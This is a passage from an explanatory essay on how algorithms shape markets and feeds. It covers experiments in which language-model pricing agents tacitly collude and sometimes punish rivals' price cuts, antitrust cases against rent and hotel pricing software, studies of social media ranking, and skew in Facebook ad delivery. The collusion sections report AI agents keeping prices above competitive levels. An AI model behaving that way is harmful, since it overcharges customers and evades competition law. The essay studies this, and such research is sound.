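Most differences between agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to lead by setting a high price, and the smaller one followed. Three agents reached higher prices than two, although they took longer, so adding competitors didn't steadily lower prices. With five agents, the increase had almost disappeared.

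Lee (2026) is less optimistic about variety in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. He tested four inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four firms. When all four firms used the same model, those using Claude earned 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, those using Gemini 72% and those using DeepSeek 24%. Firms using OpenAI's model gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

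Markets with a mixture of models were, on average, no less collusive than markets where every firm used the same model. Only the market where each firm used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models were present mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini started with high prices and tended to draw its rivals' prices up, while Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did. Although Gemini did the most to raise prices in the mixed markets, DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. A regulator who blamed the firm with the highest price could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

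The two sets of experiments are compatible, since Keppo and colleagues mostly changed the agents' goals or information, while Lee changed which company made them. Choosing a different supplier may therefore do little to protect customers if both models have the same goal and are given the same prices. Lee used each company's cheapest model and kept its reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models might behave differently.

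### Whether anyone is being punished

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that many experiments of this kind measure high prices and assume collusion. Part of the evidence that language models punish each other was that their prices moved together. But even a firm that cares only about today's profit will usually lower its price a little when a rival does. In Calvano's market, such a firm lowers its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut.

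Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. They count a response as punishment only if it goes beyond what a firm maximising today's profit would do, and if the forced cut is unprofitable. Q-learning programs passed this test clearly, cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the firm that had undercut them. Among nine language models that received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut.

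Some of the others seemed to follow crude rules. The small open model Qwen3-8B priced well above the monopoly level when costs and prices were in small units, but close to it when Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts by ten. That change is like switching currencies and shouldn't affect a firm that understands its market. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

Tran and Yu also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. The model learned to keep its price high when the rival always copied its last price, and often learned to match price cuts when the rival undercut it. Models of each kind then played against copies of themselves. Both kinds could earn almost the full cartel profit, and nobody could have distinguished them by their prices alone. Only the models trained against an undercutting rival would respond if their partner undercut them,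 and they did so in just four of nine training runs.

A theoretical result also casts doubt on whether high prices can last without punishment. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers who estimate demand while ignoring what their competitors charge. Earlier work had suggested that such sellers might set high prices by mistake and profit from them. Wu and Zeevi show that a seller who tracks competitors' prices earns more than one who doesn't, so every seller has a reason to switch, and once all of them do, prices become competitive. But their sellers always choose the price that looks best for the current period, so they can't learn to avoid retaliation. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the programs that Calvano and colleagues built.

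A customer who is overcharged this week pays the same whether the cause is punishment or a bad habit, so Keppo and colleagues concentrate on the price. The distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. If two programs overcharge from habit, a smarter rival could undercut them and take their customers, so competition might solve the problem on its own. The rival has much less to gain if the programs would retaliate.

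### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Charging a high price, or the same price as a competitor, is not enough to violate it. A plaintiff must show that the firms agreed, though the agreement may be unspoken and the evidence indirect. For example, a court may become suspicious if a firm does something that would hurt it unless its competitors did the same.

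Competition law plainly covers firms that agree to fix prices and then use software to carry out the plan, but it probably doesn't cover two firms that separately buy learning programs which then keep prices high by reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov write that independently deciding to use such software would not by itself break the competition laws of most jurisdictions. They explain that authorities look for communication between firms partly because authorities can't be sure that high prices come from collusion, and partly because a human colluder's pricing rule exists only in that person's head.

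Software could weaken both reasons. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a court could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the firm's industry, as they did with the forced price cut. The test would work even if nobody could understand the program by reading it. The court would still need a law that made the result relevant, and a way to distinguish retaliation from an ordinary response to a competitor's lower price.

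When several competitors use the same company's software, lawyers often allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the software company is the hub and deals separately with each competitor. American courts generally also look for a "rim", some understanding among the competitors themselves. Shared software usually gives investigators more to examine than two independent programs do, because somebody had to decide what data to collect from each customer and how to use that data for the others.

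### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued it, alleging that landlords gave it private information about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to competing landlords. They also alleged that some of the software's features discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

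If the allegations are correct, several people made identifiable choices: employees at RealPage decided to pool the data and designed the features, and landlords agreed to share information they would normally have kept from competitors. These choices have no counterpart in Calvano's market, where each program learned only from prices and its own sales. A landlord who followed the recommendations might still not have known how RealPage calculated them.

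RealPage settled with the Justice Department through a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the terms announced in November 2025, it may not use competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and it may train its models on private data only if the data are at least a year old. It must also change features that limited rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices, and a monitor will check that it complies. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

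The experiments by Keppo and colleagues give some support to restrictions on data, because prices rose much less when one of the two agents knew less about its rival. But the decree limits what the software can use for everyone, so it doesn't create that kind of inequality, and landlords can still look up advertised rents. It is uncertain whether the decree will lower rents.

Renters had also sued RealPage and many of its customers. In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth $359.9 million with landlords, who did not admit wrongdoing either. The landlords may have paid because they expected to lose or because a trial would have been long and expensive, so the sum is weak evidence of how much the software raised rents.

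### The hotel cases

Hotel guests made similar claims in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a lawsuit against several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, whose software recommends room prices. A district judge dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2025.

By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another. They argued instead that Cendyn's separate contracts with each hotel, taken together, restrained competition. The court disagreed, reasoning that competitors do not restrain trade merely by independently buying the same useful product. Each contract let a hotel use the software and left it free to set its own prices, and the guests did not allege that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

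In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, which the Third Circuit decided in July 2026, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of the price recommendations made by Cendyn's software. If so, the hotels had largely delegated their pricing to the software, even though their managers could overrule it.

The acceptance rate is less useful as evidence of an agreement. A hotel might accept nine recommendations in ten because it has promised to, because it trusts its competitors to do the same, or because the recommendations are good, in which case it would accept them even if no other hotel used the software. It would help to know whether managers also accepted recommendations that made sense only if competitors kept their prices high. The district judge who dismissed the Atlantic City case in 2024 pointed out that the guests had not alleged that the software pooled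 the hotels' confidential data.

The clearest difference between the allegations against RealPage and those against Cendyn is therefore the pooling of private data. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is that competitors are exchanging secrets through an intermediary. It is less reassuring for customers, because the programs in Calvano's market raised prices without private data, and the German stations could all see each other's prices in a public database.

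### Laws written for pricing software

Some legislatures have tried to make shared pricing software easier to challenge. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It defines the term as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to set or influence prices. The law also prohibits pressuring another business into adopting the price an algorithm recommends, and makes it easier for someone suing under the state's antitrust law to get past the first stage of a case. New York has gone further for housing. Since December 2025 it has restricted landlords' use of software that gathers information from several property owners and recommends rents, even if the landlords never communicated with each other.

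Both laws mainly cover competitors that use the same system. They probably would not cover two shops that each train their own program on public prices, although prices above the competitive level are hardest to trace to anyone's decision in that case. A legislature could instead ban particular pricing rules, such as immediately matching every price cut. But a shop that matches a competitor's lower price is often just competing, so a badly written ban could keep prices high.

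Garra tried three other remedies in his simulated market. Warning the models in their instructions lowered prices, but not always to the competitive level. When he reduced the models' profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, prices came close to that level, even with the instructions that had previously raised them most. Adding a competitor that entered at random had the largest effect. The experiment is small and uses only one model, and governments can't create a new competitor as easily as a programmer can. Making firms pay damages for high prices alone would also depart from current antitrust law, under which firms generally owe damages only if they have broken a rule, such as the ban on price-fixing agreements.

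## Evidence from social media feeds

Economists can compare actual prices with an estimate of what firms would charge if they competed, but nobody has such a benchmark for a feed. Researchers therefore compare engagement ranking with other orders, such as putting first the newest posts or the posts that users say they want. Engagement ranking puts first the posts that a platform expects to draw the most clicks, replies or viewing time. Researchers have used the comparisons to test whether engagement ranking shows people posts they don't want, and whether a platform would lose much by ranking posts differently.

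### What Twitter users said they wanted

In early 2023 Twitter offered users two feeds, one ranked by predicted engagement and one with the newest posts first. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) had users rate tweets from both. The table gives the differences between the feeds, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much such ratings usually vary.

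| | Engagement feed compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| How the tweets made users feel about the other side | −0.17 |
| How the tweets made users feel about their own side | +0.08 |
| Value to users of the political tweets | −0.18 |
| Value to users of all the tweets | +0.06 |

These tendencies are modest. If someone picked a political tweet at random from each feed, the user would rate the one from the chronological feed higher about 55 times in 100.

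Users valued the engagement feed's political tweets less but rated its tweets slightly higher overall, presumably because higher ratings for jokes, sport and gossip outweighed the lower ratings for politics. Predicted engagement seems to match what people value fairly well for most tweets but poorly for political ones, which can draw replies by making people angry. A company that looked only at the average rating would conclude that its ranking was a success.

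Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This feed contained less hostility to the other side than the engagement feed, but the researchers warned that such a feed might strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share.

Ratings are also a proxy for what people want, since people may tell a researcher that they want thoughtful tweets and then scroll past them. A platform could argue that clicks are better evidence. But paying attention to something doesn't show that you want more of it, just as slowing down to look at a car crash doesn't show that you want more crashes. Ratings at least record what people think of a tweet after reading it, which clicks cannot do.

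### Switching an algorithm off and on

A ranking might also change people's opinions without their noticing. In a large experiment with Meta during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

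The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had adjusted its normal algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the people who kept the algorithmic feed weren't seeing quite the usual one.

Guess and colleagues only tested switching an algorithm off for people who had used it for years, so their results don't show that ranking has little effect on politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching one on. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X (formerly Twitter) to stay on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using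 the algorithmic feed when the study began, and a quarter the chronological one.

| | Began on chronological feed: stayed | Began on chronological feed: switched algorithm on | Began on algorithmic feed: stayed | Began on algorithmic feed: switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
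| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from everyone else. Those who switched the algorithm on came to resemble the people who had used it all along, and those who switched it off continued to resemble the people who kept it on.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news and found that switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. With a shift of that size, about 53 times in 100, a random person who switched would give more conservative answers than a random person who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment, so a reverse shift of the same size should have been easy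 to see. Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own political side and the other.

### How followed accounts may explain the difference

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first hundred posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. It had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on were then more likely to follow conservative activists.

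Following an account has lasting effects, because a chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore still see posts from many of the accounts she had found through it. The Facebook and Instagram users in the 2020 experiment had probably also built up their lists of friends and pages with the help of an algorithm, which would explain why a chronological feed did not change their attitudes.

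This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the results held, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they read. Following conservative accounts can't be the whole mechanism either, since the switch led only about 4% of people to start following one. A person persuaded by a post may simply stay persuaded. X in 2023 also had a different owner from Facebook in 2020 and carried more politics.

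It is unclear whether users would object to the shift. Some of those who turned against Zelensky may have been glad to hear the arguments. But they had agreed to see a certain kind of feed, and probably few of them expected it to affect their view of a war. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

### A tilt older than the present owner

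Gauthier and colleagues point to earlier research which found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. This is relevant because Musk endorsed Trump for president in July 2024, and readers might reasonably suspect that he had ordered the tilt. In 2021 Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, reported that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they examined. The company said it didn't know why.

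It seems likely that Twitter's earlier managers wanted to increase engagement, not to help conservatives, and that something about right-wing posts, or about how people on either side reacted to them, produced more of it. If so, nobody intended the original tilt.

This evidence does not settle who is responsible for the tilt in 2023. Musk's company may have changed the size of the tilt, and an outsider who compares two feeds can't tell whether it comes from the pursuit of engagement or from a deliberate adjustment. The pattern had also been publicly reported almost two years earlier. Musk may have inherited an unintended bias, but he could have corrected it, and a company that keeps a known bias for that long is at least choosing not to look for a remedy. Correcting it would also have been a value-laden decision, because someone would have had to decide how much conservative and liberal content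 a neutral feed contains.

### Moving hostile posts down the page

A chronological feed is a crude alternative, because it discards what the algorithm does well along with what it does badly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but the figures here come from the 2024 version.

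Researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, all Democrats or Republicans, in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked them for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. After three days of unchanged feeds, the server began to move hostile posts far down the page for some participants and insert extra ones for others, while two control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

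A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group did. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the slow growth in hostility between American parties over the decades. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effects the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

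The posts also affected people's moods. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more hostile posts reported more of both. The difference had disappeared by the end of the week. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which is some evidence that people cannot easily tell when a ranking is making them angrier.

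Engagement did not change significantly, which is the important result for a platform. People who saw fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, against 1.53 in their control group. But a non-significant result can mean either that the effect is small or that the experiment was too small to detect it. Participants in the control group shared 0.74% of the posts they saw, and those with fewer hostile posts shared 0.46%, which is almost 40% less. They also liked about 16% fewer posts. Both differences could be due to chance, but a company whose income depends on sharing would still want a much larger trial before concluding that the change would not reduce its income.

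### A different feed on Bluesky

A browser extension can move, remove or add posts, but only in a feed the platform has already put together. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build entire feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky to test three feeds during the 2024 election. For eight weeks, 2,000 American users saw a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a feed with the newest posts first, or a redesigned feed. The redesigned feed ranked people who post extremely often lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely.

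The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. Its users came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and were less accurate in judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently.

After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is evidence against the idea that users must choose between a pleasant feed and an interesting one. A small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, so a platform can remove a good deal of unpleasantness by showing their posts less often. However, according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*,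 the report of the experiment, the redesigned feed did not significantly reduce the animosity that users perceived.

The engagement feed was also the researchers' own imitation of commercial feeds. Meta and X have far more data and have spent years refining their rankings, so their users might enjoy their feeds more than participants enjoyed the imitation. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the weeks after that election may have been an especially bad time to show them popular political posts.

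### Bridging-based ranking

Some researchers want platforms to rank posts by whether people who usually disagree with each other both approve of them, which they call bridging-based ranking. Suppose Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 1, while both groups rate a second post 3. The averages are equal, but a bridging ranking could score each post by the lower of its two ratings, which would put the second post first. A post would then have to appeal to both sides to reach the top. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, where users write corrections to other people's posts and a note needs support from people with differing views.

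Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new ways of ranking social media feeds. Three came from a competition they held, and two were their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each of the 9,386 participants had either one of the five rankings or an unchanged feed.

Two of the rankings moved up posts that software had classed as constructive, such as those showing compassion or curiosity, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties, such as a well-known liberal who is sceptical about immigration. The fourth applied the lower-of-two-ratings rule to estimates from the language model GPT-4o-mini of how much an average Democrat and an average Republican would value each post.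 The fifth added articles from reliable news organisations.

The table shows how each ranking changed affective polarisation and people's reported experience online, both in standard deviations, and how many seconds a day they spent on each site. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
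| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −18 | +9 | −11 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −22† | +29† | −13† |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −27† | +21† | −9 |
| Posts that both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +4 | −30† | +1 |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −23† | +11 | −2 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. People normally rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the rankings reduced this gap by about 1.5 degrees. The reduction in the warmth gap narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the reduction in the broader index, which also covers how comfortable people are with friends from each party, meets it. All five estimates have the same sign, which is encouraging, but they share a control group, so they are not independent.

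Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Piccardi's participants felt warmer towards the other party, whereas Stray's reduced the gap between their feelings towards the two parties partly by cooling towards their own.

The ranking closest to the original idea of bridging did least to reduce polarisation. Approval from both sides may matter less than supporters of bridging hoped. But the experiment used a language model's predictions of approval, which nobody had systematically checked, rather than the reactions of real Democrats and Republicans. Of the two rankings with significant effects on polarisation, one moved toxic posts down and the other added news without removing anything.

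The rankings did not change well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Participants were slightly more likely to report bad experiences online, or less likely to report good ones, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that people may dislike having their expectations contradicted. A platform that adopted either ranking would put calmer politics ahead of its users' enjoyment. That may be the right decision, but users did not ask for it, just as they did not ask for outrage.

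### What a few seconds say about slack

How much slack platforms have depends partly on how much attention a better ranking would lose.

In the headline results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Because participants used these sites only briefly on their computers, these small changes amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Total time on the three sites fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

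Even these figures are uncertain. The paper presents them as the effect of all five rankings, but they are almost identical to its results for the two constructive-post rankings alone, and it does not explain why. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives smaller changes of 17 seconds less on Facebook, 8 seconds more on X and 7 seconds less on Reddit. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the title of the team's article about the results, fairly describes X under the second ranking in the table, but on Facebook four of the five rankings appeared to reduce the time people spent.

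Nobody knows why the platforms differ. The gain on X is the most surprising result, because a company that ranks posts to hold people's attention should lose some of it when an outsider reorders them. X may be aiming at something other than time on a computer, such as subscriptions, or its engineers may not have found the ranking that holds people longest. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, as Alchian pointed out. If X could have made its feed less hostile and gained more of its users' time, competition did not prevent it from doing so.

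Facebook's 7% fall in time spent would matter more to some companies than to others. If revenue fell in proportion to time, Meta would lose some profit but would not be in danger of closing. A small network that barely covers its costs could not afford the change.

The cost to platforms also depends on what replaces engagement ranking. In the 2020 experiment, Meta's users spent much less time on its platforms when given a chronological feed, and people on X who switched the algorithm on were less likely to cut back their use. A law that banned engagement ranking could therefore be expensive for platforms. Ranking the most hostile posts lower seems to cost them far less, which fits what Facebook found when it stopped counting the angry emoji.

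But the benefit and the downside may both be small for the same reason. A ranking that changes only some of what people see, on one of their devices, probably won't change their habits or opinions much. These experiments show that platforms have room for modest improvements. To reduce polarisation by ten degrees instead of one and a half, a platform might have to change its feed so much that people noticed and left, but no one has tested this.

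### What a browser extension cannot test

None of these experiments measured revenue. The extension used by Stray and colleagues left the advertisements in place, and the researchers had no access to the platforms' financial accounts. Time spent on a platform is an imperfect substitute for revenue. A minute spent on a shopping video may earn the platform more than a minute spent on a political quarrel, and advertisers may pay extra to appear in a calmer feed, as Zuckerberg has implied. In that case revenue could rise even as time falls, though it could also fall while time stays the same if calmer users click on fewer advertisements.

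The extensions worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, where participants could still see the old ranking. This probably made the effects on polarisation smaller. Participants who spent less time on Facebook on their computers may also have spent more time on it on their phones, which the extensions could not record.

The participants were also unusual. Stray's team contacted more than 250,000 people to find their sample and included only those who kept the extension installed for at least a week. About half of them answered a later survey. People who disliked the idea of researchers rearranging their feeds would have refused at the start, but a platform reranking its own feeds would have to include them.

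A more serious limitation is that everyone else's feed stayed the same. An experiment with a few thousand users is too small to give people a reason to change what they post, but they would have one if Facebook changed its ranking for all its users. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects this to help, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write in a way that appeals to both sides, and because less polarised users share less polarising material. They may be right, but people could also game the new measure. Those who now film quarrels could learn to produce sentimental stories that software classes as compassionate.

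These studies also don't show what would happen if only one company changed its ranking. The trap that Alexander describes depends on users leaving for a rival that still offers the livelier feed. Stray's participants had the same new ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit, so switching between them would not have brought the old feed back, at least on a computer. In that respect the experiment is closer to a law that binds all three companies than to one company choosing to change. Piccardi and colleagues changed only X, but their experiment lasted a week, and people don't usually leave a network that quickly.

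The platforms could answer most of these questions. A company could change its ranking for everyone in one country, including on phones, and compare its revenue there with revenue in similar countries over a year or two. That would give posters time to adapt and users time to leave. Outsiders can't run such a test on Facebook or X. Some members of Stray's team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, where people could choose a bridging feed without an extension. Their work would show whether people want such a feed, but not what it would cost Meta to provide one.

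## Evidence from advertising and health care allocation

Platforms also decide who sees the advertisements in a feed. For most products it hardly matters if more men than women see one, but it matters more for jobs, homes and loans, where American law prohibits discrimination in advertising. An advertisement can reach mostly one group even though nobody told the software to favour that group. Similarly, software used in American health care passed over many Black patients who needed extra help, even though it took no account of race.

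### A job advertisement that more men saw

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The website ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2 million times. Among people aged 35 to 44, men saw it 45% more often.

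Women clicked on 0.167% of the advertisements they saw, compared with 0.131% for men, so a lack of interest among women doesn't seem to explain the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men. The gap wasn't significantly wider in countries where fewer women work or go to school, so the software doesn't seem to have picked up local prejudice.

Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that the careers advertisement reached fewer women because advertising to women cost more. Advertisers compete in an auction for each chance to show someone an advertisement, and Facebook recommended higher bids for women than for men, especially for younger women. Women do much of the household shopping, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to buy something. Retailers can therefore profit by paying more to reach women, so a careers website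 that bids the same for everyone will be outbid more often for women than for men.

Suppose the website has £16 to spend. A view by a man costs 1p, a view by a woman costs 1.5p, and there are 1,000 of each for sale. Software that buys as many views as possible buys all the men's views first, for £10, and spends the remaining £6 on 400 views by women, for a total of 1,400. If it had to reach both sexes equally, it could buy 640 views by each, or 1,280 in total, which is 120 fewer.

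Nobody in this example has to prefer men. The website's owners want to reach both sexes. The engineer wrote a rule that saves advertisers money and doesn't mention sex. The shampoo company pushes up the price of women's attention only to sell shampoo, and has probably never heard of the website. Paying for clicks instead of views wouldn't solve the problem. Even if women clicked 27% more often, as they did in the real campaign, their clicks would still cost more because reaching them costs 50% more.

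The imbalance also depends on the budget. With £10 the website would reach no women, and with £25 it could buy every view and reach both sexes equally. Advertisers with smaller budgets may therefore get more lopsided audiences.

The economist Gary Becker argued that competition should reduce discrimination, because an employer willing to hire people others reject can hire them for less. In advertising, the group that misses out is more expensive to reach, so competition has the opposite effect. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing Facebook's code would not have warned a regulator, because it would probably have shown only a rule for keeping advertisers' costs down. The regulator would also have needed to know what retailers were bidding.

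The evidence that women's attention costs more is partly indirect. The website paid about 12 cents per click for both men and women. This is consistent with the explanation, because the website set the same maximum bid for both and would have lost the more expensive auctions, but it means the higher price appears only in Facebook's recommended bids. The same kind of campaign also reached more men on three other platforms. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the problem would apply equally to housing, insurance or shoes.

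### Prices and predictions

Facebook's auction depends on money, but it also favours advertisements that the company predicts a user will find relevant. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to separate the effects of money and predicted relevance.

To measure the effect of prices, the researchers ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male with very low budgets and less than 45% male with high ones. This matches the pattern in the invented example, where an advertiser with a larger budget can reach more women.

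The researchers then kept the budget the same and changed the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male on average, while one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female. Because both ran at the same time for the same target audience, they faced the same competition from other advertisers, so prices alone can't explain a difference that large.

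To test whether Facebook was simply responding to who clicked, Ali and colleagues made photographs almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all American users, the audience was about 60% male for advertisements with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interest, and about 45% male for those with hidden pictures of stereotypically female interest. Because users couldn't see the pictures, their reactions couldn't explain the difference. Facebook's software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would like them.

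The same thing happened with real job listings. The researchers specified the same target audience for every advertisement, but the audiences reached were different. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was 72% Black, and others reached one that was 51% Black.

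These predictions may be right on average, since fewer women than men may want to be lumberjacks, but that doesn't help a woman who does. Ali and colleagues point out that she could pick up a magazine aimed at men, whereas on Facebook she would find it very hard to learn which advertisements she was missing. They don't claim that every skewed audience is wrong, and few people would object to the one for cosmetics. They tested only their own advertisements, so their figures may not be typical of advertisements for the jobs they chose.

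### Meta's system for reducing skew

Facebook had recently settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job or credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. The settlements did not address skew in who sees an ad after the advertiser has chosen a broad audience. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development also sued over housing ads in 2019, Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination.

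Meta settled with the Justice Department in 2022, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" for housing advertisements. It later voluntarily applied the system to job and credit advertisements.

The system compares the views an advertisement gets from each group with that group's share of all the advertising views in the eligible audience, meaning recent users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The difference is the variance:

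variance = ½ × (sum of the differences between each group's two shares)

If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views, but men account for 40% of an advertisement's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. A tenth of the advertisement's views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta must keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race to the same limit for 81% of them. It estimates people's race from their surnames and ZIP codes.

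*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if too many men are seeing an advertisement, Meta's software changes the bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. The software receives a summary of each user and the latest measurement of the skew, but not anyone's sex or race. If this works, the result is the same as if the software had used sex and race directly. Meta's original objective didn't refer to any group, and the company had to start measuring groups to treat them more equally.

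### What an outside audit found

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of advertisements, for products such as golf and university courses. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all of them with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance by sex was usually small either way. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging across the advertisements that the system had adjusted. This assumes that the system reaches its target on average, which may make it look more accurate than it is.

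Skew persisted when researchers labelled an advertisement for a hair product as a job or credit offer rather than a housing offer. Its audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. With the job or credit label, the variance stayed above 10%. This was one advertisement tested on three audiences, but it suggests that the system reduces skew less where the settlement doesn't set a target.

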